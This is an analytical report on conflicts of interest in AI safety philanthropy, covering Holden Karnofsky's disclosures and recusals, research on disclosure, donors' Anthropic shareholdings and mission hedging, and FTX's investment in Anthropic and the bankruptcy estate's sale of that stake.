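The internal process has since become more detailed. According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, every grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who provides financial support, wherever these might overlap with the investigator's grants. The legal team reviews the list, consults the leadership and recommends a remedy. In order of severity, the possible remedies are:

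1. telling the other people who approve the grant
2. having an independent reviewer assess it
3. taking the investigator off it altogether

The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, the risk of bias or perceived unfairness, and whether anyone else could do the review. An employee's failure to disclose a conflict can count as a performance issue. The policy also limits trading in shares of companies on a restricted list. It does not provide for publishing the lists or the recusals.

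In a 2025 version, one of Open Philanthropy's examples was an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Karnofsky's situation after 2021 was similar but harder to handle, because Anthropic raised its money from investors and did not need his organisation's grants. The risk was that grants to others, such as researchers who test its models or groups that lobby for stricter laws, might help or harm his wife's company. A rule about family members on a grantee's staff would not cover this, but a list of all relevant interests might, if the investigator and the lawyers think broadly enough.

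The current policy also discourages staff from sitting on boards, "especially on the boards of grantees or potential grantees", because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with a grantmaker's job. Coefficient Giving suggests that staff attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. The policy allows exceptions, so Coefficient Giving could still approve an arrangement like the one with OpenAI, but supporters of the arrangement would have to argue for it.

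### What Karnofsky disclosed after his wife co-founded Anthropic

Karnofsky disclosed his marriage on his blog, *Cold Takes*, and said that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He has also said that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the marriage if he wasn't sure the other person knew.

There is much less information about what Karnofsky did as a grantmaker. In mid-2021, months after Anthropic's founding, he announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Alexander Berger would become co-chief executive and take charge of global health, farm animal welfare and several other causes. Karnofsky wrote that he would continue to oversee grantmaking on the risks of advanced AI. He did not mention Anthropic or any limit on his decisions.

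He stepped back in stages over the next three years. In February, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would take about three months off, starting on 8 March, to work directly on AI safety. He planned to begin with safety standards that laboratories would at first enforce on themselves and that governments might enforce later. The Alignment Research Center, which his former housemate Christiano had founded, was already working on such standards. Karnofsky said he was taking leave because powerful AI might arrive soon and because he preferred building organisations to running one indefinitely.

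A forum user asked Karnofsky how he would handle his conflict of interest, since companies could use self-regulation to avoid government regulation. He answered that he might only give advice, without formal powers, or decide that he couldn't work on standards at all. It seemed appropriate to him, for the moment, to explore options and give non-authoritative advice. He added that AI company employees, whose conflict was more direct than his, would also have to take part in such discussions.

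That July, Karnofsky (2023) said in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he would stay on as Director of AI Strategy, again without mentioning a conflict or a recusal. He left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, in April 2024, and this time gave his marriage as part of the reason. He wrote that his work "no longer involves significant involvement in grantmaking", that confusion about this was a serious problem, and that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role, especially given his wife's job. He remained on its board, at least for the time being. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) praised his long record but did not mention the conflict. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Karnofsky was working at Anthropic by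 January 2025 and that the company had not announced the hire.

No public record shows that Karnofsky recused himself from any grant decision because of these ties, either in 2017 or after his wife co-founded Anthropic. The organisation's policy keeps such things internal, so he may have done so privately. From early 2021 until his leave in March 2023, he was in charge of AI grantmaking while his wife helped run an AI company, and outsiders don't know what safeguards applied. They also can't tell exactly when his part in grants ended, since the phrase "significant involvement" leaves room for lesser involvement.

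The move to Carnegie did not satisfy another forum user, Adam Scholl, who thought the conflict was more alarming for someone trying to influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most money to lose if governments paused AI development, and asked whether Karnofsky would do anything to reduce the conflict, such as selling shares.

Karnofsky replied two weeks later that selling the shares would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, with or without equity. He called it "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". He pointed out that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he believed that nearly everything he advocated would either lower the value of the shares or leave it unchanged. Readers would have to decide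 for themselves how much to discount his work.

### Can readers discount a conflict once they know of it?

An experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005 suggests that people are bad at this. Cain describes the method in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, each played either an adviser or an estimator for six rounds. In each round the estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins, and earned more the closer they came. They saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. The advisers could examine it closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

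The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator's guess was accurate, so both players had the same goal. They paid the others more when the guess was high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. In half of the conflicted conditions, the estimator saw a disclosure that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed, printed directly below the advice in large, bold, underlined type. Advisers also earned money for accurate private estimates of each jar, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they recommended.

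The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned more for | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | within $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | more than $7 higher |

Conflicted advisers therefore overstated the average value by about 11% when their incentive was not disclosed, and by about 33% when it was. Cain and his colleagues suggest two explanations. Advisers may expect estimators to discount their advice and exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel that exaggeration is fairer once estimators have been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Estimators generally did not discount the advice enough, so disclosure could leave them worse off.

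Discounting is difficult even with a very specific warning. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high or low. The students' answers still moved towards the figure they had seen, and the warnings had no significant effect.

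Later experiments have given mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review work by three groups of researchers who found that disclosure can reduce bias when people get feedback on past advice and advisers can build a reputation, when people can punish bad advisers, or when advisers follow a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker doubt that these findings apply widely. In one of the experiments, for example, advisers knew the true value to within a very narrow range and many gave figures outside it, so feedback exposed them as liars. In medicine, the adviser usually believes what he says and the right answer is uncertain, so feedback can't expose him in the same way.

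Cain was defending his own experiments here, and the article declares no conflicts of interest. Still, his distinction fits AI safety well. In the last three rounds of the coin-jar experiment, the researchers announced what each jar was worth, but a foundation learns the true value of a grant to reduce AI risk only decades later, if ever. A grantmaker who favours a friend's project almost always has a respectable argument for it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment and found that mandatory disclosure could make things worse even when advisers had reputations to protect. They also suggest that the requirement may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but competition is weak in a field where one organisation supplies most of the money.

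The comparison with a foundation is inexact because Karnofsky's colleagues knew him well and could ask questions or get a second opinion, whereas the students were anonymous to one another and had only a note. Nobody has run the experiment on grantmakers, and one who cares about looking fair might treat a friend's application more harshly than a stranger's.

The experiments also test only whether disclosure helps the person receiving advice make a better guess. A published disclosure reaches other people too, including journalists, rival applicants and critics, who can notice a pattern or ask for an independent review. Much of the criticism of the OpenAI grant's personal ties depends on the two sentences that Open Philanthropy published in 2017. The research therefore gives little support for secrecy, and more for keeping people with conflicts out of the decision instead of relying on everyone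 else to allow for the conflict. Cain and Banker think disclosure's most serious drawback may be that organisations relying on it put less effort into removing conflicts.

### Where recusal works, and where it means leaving

Recusal deals with the problem more directly, and it is easy when one employee has a tie to one applicant. In 2017, Karnofsky could have left the OpenAI decision to others, but the deal centered on him and many of them worked for him. Someone else could also have taken the board seat. The partnership would have lost some of his authority, but a director without family at OpenAI could have judged its safety work.

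After 2021, recusal became much harder. Almost any large AI grant could affect Anthropic's interests, by influencing which researchers had funding to work elsewhere, which evaluators could afford to test its models or which laws had well-financed supporters. If Karnofsky had recused himself from every such decision, he would have had little left to do as head of AI grantmaking. A narrower rule, covering only grants that dealt directly with Anthropic or its rivals, would have been practical, but he would still have shaped the strategy behind all the other grants and managed the people who made the decisions he sat out. He could recuse himself completely only by leaving, which he did after about three years.

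Coefficient Giving could make its current recusals easier to check while still protecting some privacy. On a grant's page, it could state that the usual decision-maker took no part because of a personal tie, and who decided instead, without naming the other person or describing the relationship. Some readers would guess who it was, because the field is small. But readers would know that a recusal had happened, and most don't need to know the details of the relationship.

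## AI safety donors who own shares in Anthropic

Anthropic was a company from the start and sold shares to its early backers, including two of the largest donors to AI safety, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, took no shares when it funded OpenAI in 2017. Recusal is little help when a donor owns shares in Anthropic, because his wealth pays for all of his grants.

### The first investors

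In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a start-up's first large sale of shares to investors. It planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust. Tallinn led the round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit.

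The round was about four times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and it raised the same worry about funding more capable AI. Anthropic had to build large models to study their safety, so the investors' money paid for more capable AI as well as safety research. But a company receives money for its shares only when it first sells them, so Anthropic gets nothing when an investor keeps old shares or sells them to someone else. Whether Tallinn and Moskovitz were right to invest in 2021 is therefore a separate question from whether they are right to hold the shares now.

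Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led a larger round the following year. Anthropic again named Tallinn among the investors, but not Moskovitz. Neither announcement gave the amount each investor put in. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, estimates that Moskovitz invested between $20 million and $50 million in total.

### Tallinn's reasons, and his doubts

Before investing in Anthropic, Tallinn was an early backer of DeepMind and served on its board until Google bought it in 2014. He has said he invests in AI companies to have a voice inside them and to displace investors who don't care about safety.

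His second reason holds only if Anthropic could have raised the money without him. In that case, his investment didn't speed anything up, and it kept out a less careful investor. Otherwise, he helped start another competitor in a race he wanted to slow down. Anthropic did raise more money in 2022, but that round is poor evidence that ordinary investors would have funded the company, because the man who led the round was another effective altruist, spending money that belonged to FTX's customers.

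Tallinn came to have doubts himself. In a 2023 interview with the news site Semafor, he said he admired Anthropic's focus on safety but described the arrival of another such company as "proliferation". He wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be doing work this dangerous. Earlier that year he had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but Anthropic did not stop.

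Secondary accounts disagree about whether Tallinn's investment gave him a seat on Anthropic's board. Some describe him as a director, who votes and owes the company legal duties, and others as an observer, who attends meetings without a vote. He was not a director in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) appointed the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell to the board. *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors* (Chowdhry, 2026) names Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps among the directors Liddell joined. Tallinn may have been an observer earlier, but neither he nor the company seems to have published anything that settles the question.

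### How much Moskovitz and Tuna moved

Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (November 2025) reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a "nonprofit vehicle to reinvest its returns". It didn't name the vehicle or say when they moved the stake.

Other writers have added details, but none of these come from a document that lists the shares. Longterm Wiki dates the transfer to November 2025, apparently because the article came out then. In a social media post calling for a congressional investigation of Anthropic, Bass (2026) wrote that Good Ventures Foundation held the shares, that they made up most of its portfolio, and that they were now worth more than $7.7 billion.

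Bass's valuation can be reconstructed from his claim that the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, so the stake would have been about 0.8% of the company, which is worth $7.7 billion at a valuation of about $950 billion. But Fortune's $500 million figure may have been a more recent value. By September 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so a $500 million stake would have been less than 0.3% of the company.

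The value of a donor's stake in Anthropic depends on the date used. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November 2026, but had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later.

| When the stake was worth $500 million | Share of Anthropic | Value if Anthropic is worth $1 trillion | Value if Anthropic is worth $1.76 trillion |
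|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0.81% | $8.1 billion | $14.3 billion |
| September 2025 | 0.27% | $2.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

These figures are all somewhat too high, because Anthropic has issued new shares since 2025, which reduces each existing shareholder's percentage. A value of "over $7 billion" is therefore plausible for late November 2026, but so is one nearer $2 billion.

Tax filings could show whether Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares, because US private foundations list their investments in a public annual return, Form 990-PF. The foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 gives total assets of $5.86 billion, including $2.41 billion in company shares. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives total assets of $7.94 billion for June 2024. Both dates are earlier than any reported date for the transfer.

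A newer return seems to put the total at about $10.1 billion, but that number comes from Kindora, a directory of funders, which doesn't label it clearly. Kindora dates the return to 2026, but the grants it lists include one for a training programme's winter 2024–25 session, so the return probably covers the year to June 2025.

If the foundation did receive the shares in early 2025, they would have been worth $500 million, or about 5% of its $10.1 billion. If they then grew to $7.7 billion while everything else stayed the same, they would be about 45% of the foundation's assets, a little short of the majority that Bass describes. The couple may also have used a different charity.

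Anthropic doesn't have to disclose in its S-1 the stake of an outside investor who owns 1% and isn't selling in the offering. US rules require a company to name its directors and top executives, anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, and shareholders who are selling in the offering.

### What the transfer changes

If the vehicle is a charity, Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer keep the gains on these shares, because US law forbids charities from paying their profits to the people who run them. They may have given up several billion dollars. This is good evidence that they don't fund AI safety to get richer, although they may also own Anthropic shares outside the vehicle. Longterm Wiki calls the $500 million only a portion of their stake. Tallinn doesn't seem to have announced a similar transfer.

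The couple probably still control the shares. At Good Ventures Foundation, for example, Tuna is president, Moskovitz is secretary and treasurer, and they are two of the three directors. Like any donor who plans to give the gains away, they still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, and they might have to cut grants if the share price fell.

Good Ventures Foundation spent $377 million on charity in the year to June 2024, according to ProPublica. A $7.7 billion holding in Anthropic could double that giving, because US law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year, and 5% of $7.7 billion is $385 million. A bad year for Anthropic could undo much of the increase.

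A hypothetical foundation has $10 billion, holds 35% of it in one stock, and gives away 5% of its assets each year. If the share price halves, the foundation loses 17.5% of its assets.

| Share price | Foundation's total assets | Part of assets in the one stock | Yearly giving at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $8.25 billion | 21% | $413 million |
| Stays the same | $10 billion | 35% | $500 million |
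| Doubles | $13.5 billion | 52% | $675 million |
| Triples | $17 billion | 62% | $850 million |

When the shares rise, the foundation becomes more dependent on the company even if it buys no more of them. It therefore has the most to lose from a fall when it has the most money. Anthropic lost roughly two-fifths of its market value in the nine days after its first close, which is not far short of a halving.

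Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, has an endowment like this. At the end of June 2025, it held A$3.7 billion of its A$7.0 billion in Fortescue, the iron ore company that Andrew Forrest founded, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Financial Report 2024/2025*. It has been diversifying the rest. The Fortescue shares provided A$487.9 million, or 74%, of that year's A$661.4 million in investment income.

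Minderoo can spend that income without selling its shares. Fast-growing companies like Anthropic usually pay no dividends, so a foundation that owns their shares has to sell some to spend any of the gains.

### Holding shares for influence

One argument for safety donors owning shares in Anthropic is that a shareholder can vote, question executives and complain in public. This was a serious argument in 2021, when Anthropic was small and needed cash, and Jaan Tallinn, as the lead investor in its first big round, could have asked for a lot. If he won any concessions on safety, they aren't publicly known.

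The argument is much weaker now. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Someone who owns 0.8% of the shares has about 0.4% of the general vote and can use it only on the minority of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

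One could reply that Anthropic needs some shareholders who care about safety. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, describes pressure from shareholders to profit from a technology that the company's leaders call an existential threat. A foundation that owns shares could push for safety instead, and the founders might well listen to an early backer they have known for years. But they would probably still listen to him if he sold his shares, and he could then criticise the company without losing money.

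### Holding shares for the returns

The gains so far are a strong argument for having held the shares. If the shares are worth $7.7 billion, they are worth more than the roughly $7 billion that Smith reports Coefficient Giving has directed in total. If the couple had sold for $500 million in early 2025 and put the money in an index fund, charities would have missed out on most of that value.

The foundation's past gain on its Anthropic shares is the same whether it holds or sells, so the choice depends on how the shares will perform from now on. Anyone can buy them on the stock exchange, so unless the foundation knows something other investors don't, it should expect roughly the return that other equally risky investments offer. If it does know something because its staff have friends at Anthropic, trading on that may be illegal.

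Foundations also have a reason to be more cautious than rich individuals. They usually fund their best opportunities first, so losing a billion dollars does more harm than gaining a billion does good. If a foundation that pays salaries at dozens of small organisations has to cut funding suddenly, some of them will lay off staff, and a later windfall won't bring those people back.

### Mission hedging

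Mission hedging means owning something that will gain value if the thing you fear happens. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed a version of the idea for foundations. For example, an environmental charity might buy oil shares because they will do well if people burn a lot of oil, which would also give the charity more work to do. An AI safety funder might own Anthropic shares for the same reason.

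In this example, which uses invented numbers, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. A foundation can put $100 into a diversified fund, which will be worth $100 either way, or into Anthropic shares, which will be worth $180 if progress is fast and $20 if it is slow. Both investments are worth $100 on average. But a dollar of safety funding does three units of good if progress is fast, because the danger is greater, and only one if it is slow.

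| Investment | Good done if progress is fast | Good done if progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified fund | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Anthropic shares | 540 | 20 | 280 |

The shares do 40% more good for the same average return, because they provide money when it is most useful. In general, if *R* is what each invested dollar turns into and *V* is the good that a dollar does when the foundation spends it, then

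E[*RV*] = E[*R*] × E[*V*] + Cov(*R*, *V*)

where E means the average over the possible futures, and Cov, the covariance, is positive when *R* and *V* tend to be high together. In the example, this gives 1 × 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 units of good per dollar invested, compared with 2 for the fund.

The argument fails if the covariance is negative. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good in the fast future and three in the slow one. The Anthropic shares then do 120 units of good on average, and the fund still does 200.

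Funding across the AI safety field could realistically come to depend on Anthropic's share price. If the price soars, Anthropic's founders and employees will also have a great deal of money to give away, and many of them want to fund AI safety. The field might then have more money than it can use well, and little time left to use it. If the price collapses, those donors will have less to give at the same time as the foundation, and each remaining dollar will matter more.

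Anthropic's shares also hedge against only some of the dangers. They should do well if AI advances quickly and Anthropic is among the leaders. They may do badly if a rival builds a dangerous system, and would probably crash if Anthropic itself caused a disaster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's shares would be one of the worst hedges for a donor who agreed with them.

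Shares in a mixture of chip makers, cloud companies and several AI developers would follow AI progress more closely, and would give the foundation less reason to favour any one company. But even a good hedge creates a conflict of interest for a funder with influence over AI policy, because it pays the funder when AI speeds up, and part of the funder's job may be to slow it down. Mission hedging therefore makes most sense for an investor who can't affect the outcome.

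Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz is known to have given it as his reason for holding Anthropic shares.

### Selling, blind trusts and spending down

Selling the shares would end the financial tie, and selling is now fairly easy. Early shareholders often have to wait some months after an IPO, but they can then sell on the open market. Transformer reported that even before the IPO, would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell.

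Tax is a small obstacle to selling shares held in a private foundation. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation sold about $2.01 billion of publicly traded securities that had a cost basis of $235 million, and it paid 1.39% tax on its net investment income. At that rate, it would owe less than $100 million in tax on a $7 billion gain.

The foundation could also commit in advance to selling a fixed fraction of its shares every quarter. Its staff wouldn't have to decide when Anthropic was overpriced, and nobody could read a sale as a judgement on the company. The foundation would miss some gains if the share price kept rising, but that seems acceptable for an AI safety funder. Even with this schedule, its staff might be too fond of Anthropic.

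In a blind trust, a trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what they are. Politicians use this arrangement, but it does little to hide a single well-known holding from its owner. Moskovitz and Tuna would know they had put in Anthropic shares and would have to assume the shares were still there. The trust would become blind only after the trustee had sold the shares and bought something else. Secrecy would be even harder for a private foundation, because its public tax return lists its investments.

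Spending down, or giving everything away by a set date, appeals to donors who think the next few years will decide how AI turns out. But they would have to sell their shares first, because giving them directly to grantees would make the groups that test and criticise Anthropic its shareholders. The amounts would also be difficult to manage, since spending $7.7 billion over five years would mean giving about $1.5 billion a year, more than twice the roughly $566 million that all the AI safety funders tracked by Manifund gave in 2025.

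The couple could instead spend the Anthropic money on other causes. Coefficient Giving already does something similar with its own investments in AI companies, giving the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. If the proceeds from the Anthropic shares went only to global health, a fall in the share price would mean fewer bed nets but need not affect AI safety grants. However, Good Ventures funds both causes, so the couple could make up the loss with money that would otherwise have gone to AI safety. The arrangement would protect AI safety grants only if they fixed the AI safety budget in advance and kept to it regardless of the share price.

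## FTX's investment in Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried put far more money into Anthropic than Tallinn or Moskovitz did, using other people's money. Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B, its second large sale of shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (29 April 2022). Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, supplied $500 million of it.

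The other investors Anthropic named were Tallinn, Jim McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Singh, FTX's head of engineering, later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. The announcement named no ordinary venture capital firm. Anthropic had raised $124 million the year before, and Alameda's investment made up about 71% of the company's total funding to that point.

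The deal predated its announcement. The *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), under which Clifton Bay Investments, Alameda's renamed investment arm, later sold the shares, traces the stake to an "M-SAFE" dated 5 October 2021. A SAFE is a short contract in which an investor pays a start-up for shares to be issued at a later funding round. In October 2021, Anthropic was less than a year old and the FTX Future Fund did not yet exist.

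Sources differ on the size of FTX's stake in Anthropic, mostly because they describe different dates. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese business article whose title means "the most regrettable investment in history", puts the original stake at about 13.56%, which implies that Anthropic was worth $3.7 billion. By early 2024, the stake had shrunk to about 7.8% because Anthropic had issued many more shares to other investors. The shares carried no voting rights, according to cryptonewz (2024).

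### Where the $500 million came from

To trade on FTX, customers sent dollars to bank accounts, many of which belonged to Alameda. FTX credited the customers' balances on the exchange, and Alameda was supposed to keep the dollars safe for them, but it spent much of the money.

Peter Easton, an accounting professor at Notre Dame, traced the payments on behalf of the prosecution and testified on 18 October 2023. A group of customers attached the transcript to *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a filing in FTX's bankruptcy case. Many of the accounts mixed customers' deposits with other money, so Easton calculated the minimum that must have come from customers. For example, Alameda invested $300 million in a firm called K5 from accounts that had received only $127 million from other sources, so at least $173 million must have come from customers.

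Prosecutors showed a Slack message in which Bankman-Fried told colleagues that they had to wire $500 million to Anthropic from an account belonging to Alameda's investment arm. Easton traced customers' money through several Alameda accounts that took deposits, into one that did not, and from there to Anthropic in a transfer of exactly $500 million. Kavuri and his fellow customers say that Bankman-Fried admitted the source of the money when he testified two weeks later.

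Bankman-Fried's lawyers wanted to tell the jury how much FTX's Anthropic shares had gained in value. Prosecutors asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to exclude this as irrelevant, according to Blockworks' *Could FTX's Anthropic investment recoup lost billions?*, and he agreed. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023. When Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, the judge compared him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins. FTX's customers had carried the risk of losing everything on a start-up without being asked.

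### The Future Fund and its grantees

Easton testified that customers' money also went to charitable foundations and political contributions, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business. From February to November 2022, Bankman-Fried was funding AI safety groups through the Future Fund while controlling the largest investment in an AI company that those groups might need to criticise. The grants and the investment both came from a fortune that depended on his customers' deposits.

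Bankman-Fried had a conflict of interest even before the theft became public, because his grants could affect the value of his shares. The investment was public, so grantees could have known about it. No public evidence shows that the fund favoured Anthropic, though the fund operated so briefly that bias would have been hard to spot.

The fund's staff, including Avital Balwit, who later joined Anthropic, resigned together on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In a joint statement, they questioned the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses that had funded their grants, and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. It had no endowment that would outlast FTX. Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other funding because of its promises.

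Grantees that had already received their money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate, the body that gathers its assets to repay creditors, recover some payments the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. The estate can do this if the company was insolvent and got less than fair value in return, even if the recipient didn't know anything was wrong. Grants are especially vulnerable to these claims because the donor gets nothing of financial value back. A charity that has already spent the money on salaries still owes it.

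The largest known settlement in effective altruism involved Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several of the movement's organisations. In late 2023 its British and American arms agreed to pay about $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's organisation, said without waiting for a demand that it would return its $1.25 million grant, because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. FTX's lawyers also went to court for records of $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

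Anthropic was in a much stronger legal position than the charities. It had given Alameda shares in exchange for the $500 million, and the law protects someone who gives fair value in good faith. The estate also had little reason to undo the purchase, since by 2024 the shares were worth more than Alameda had paid for them.

### How the estate sold the shares

The estate first tried to sell the shares in 2023 but stopped in June after months of talks with potential buyers, cryptonewz reports. It returned to the bankruptcy court in February 2024 to ask for permission to sell them privately.

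Kavuri and colleagues objected that the estate had no right to sell the shares. They argued that customers had never given up ownership of their deposits, so they also owned whatever Alameda bought with those deposits. If the sale went ahead, they wanted advance notice, a chance to bid with what FTX owed them, and a separate account for the proceeds. The dispute was partly about who would bear losses, because FTX's other creditors would have no claim on the shares if they belonged to customers.

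The two sides compromised, according to ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic*, and Judge John Dorsey approved the sale on 22 February. The estate then sold everything in two rounds:

| Date of agreement or court filing | Shares | Price per share | Proceeds | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2024 | 29.5 million | $30.0045 | $884 million | Mubadala, $500 million |
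| 31 May 2024 | 15.1 million | about $30 | $452 million | G Squared, $135 million |
| Total | 44.5 million | | $1.336 billion | |

Mathews and Goldman's figure of $884 million therefore covers only the March sale. Patrick's *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* describes the second sale, and BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* gives the filing date. FTX had paid about $11.20 a share, so the estate received around 2.7 times the original investment.

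Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, paid $500 million for 37% of the stake, the amount FTX had paid for all of it. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried began his career, spent $100 million. Its head of quantitative research, Craig Falls, bought another $20 million of shares for himself, according to Unchained.

The 24 buyers in March also included charitable foundations. The Ford Foundation bought $5 million of shares and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought $1 million. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, bought $1.5 million. Ford and Omidyar both fund work on how AI affects society, so some of the AI funders that acquired Anthropic shares through FTX's bankruptcy are well outside effective altruism.

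The FTX estate got a normal price for its Anthropic stake. Its total proceeds imply a value of about $17 billion for Anthropic, and Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) mentions valuations of $15 billion and $18.4 billion from the preceding months. These figures don't support the claim by Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, that the buyers paid "firesale prices". Anthropic then grew far faster than the market expected.

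The proceeds went towards repaying customers and other creditors, and added about a fifth to the $6.4 billion in cash that the estate already had. FTX's lawyers had said in January 2024 that they expected to repay customers in full, meaning the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022. Bitcoin cost less than $17,000 then, and nearly four times as much by the time of the March sale. Customers who had held bitcoin on FTX therefore got back its 2022 dollar value with interest, which was not enough to buy the same amount of bitcoin again.

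### What the stake would be worth now

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Applying FTX's 2024 percentage stake to that value gives the $117.6 billion reported in *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026). That figure is much too high because it ignores the many shares Anthropic has issued since 2024.

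Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) values FTX's former holding at $43.28 billion by multiplying the number of shares by the first day's closing price of $97.17. That value implies a holding of about 445 million shares, or roughly 2.5% of Anthropic. FTX had held 44.5 million shares, so the calculation works only if each had become ten by the IPO, which a ten-for-one share split would explain.

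| Date | Anthropic's value | FTX's former shares | If FTX still owned 7.84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO price, 18 November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $37.0 billion | $117.6 billion |
| First day's close, 19 November | $1.76 trillion | $43.3 billion | $138 billion |
| Nine days later | about $1 trillion | about $25 billion | about $78 billion |

Even the middle column overstates what the estate could have collected. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares in the IPO, and an owner trying to sell 445 million more would have pushed the price down. Customers would also have had to wait at least another two and a half years for this part of their money, with most of it depending on one start-up. An estate that owes people money has good reason not to take that risk for them, even though it would have paid off very well.

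### Did Anthropic do wrong by taking the money?

No public evidence suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew the money was stolen. Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, both well-known technology investors, had also trusted Bankman-Fried, and investors valued FTX at $32 billion at its peak. Start-ups don't normally audit their investors, and Anthropic had less access to FTX's accounts than FTX's shareholders did.

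Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that Bankman-Fried had seemed a natural backer because he was optimistic about AI's progress and cared about safety. But Amodei said he had also seen enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out to be far worse than Amodei had imagined.

This account is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic gave a criminal power over its work. But if Amodei doubted Bankman-Fried enough to deny him votes, he could also have asked where the $500 million in cash was coming from, an unusual amount for a 40-person laboratory with no product. More questions might not have uncovered anything, because FTX lied to its auditors and investors. Anthropic has not said publicly what checks it made.

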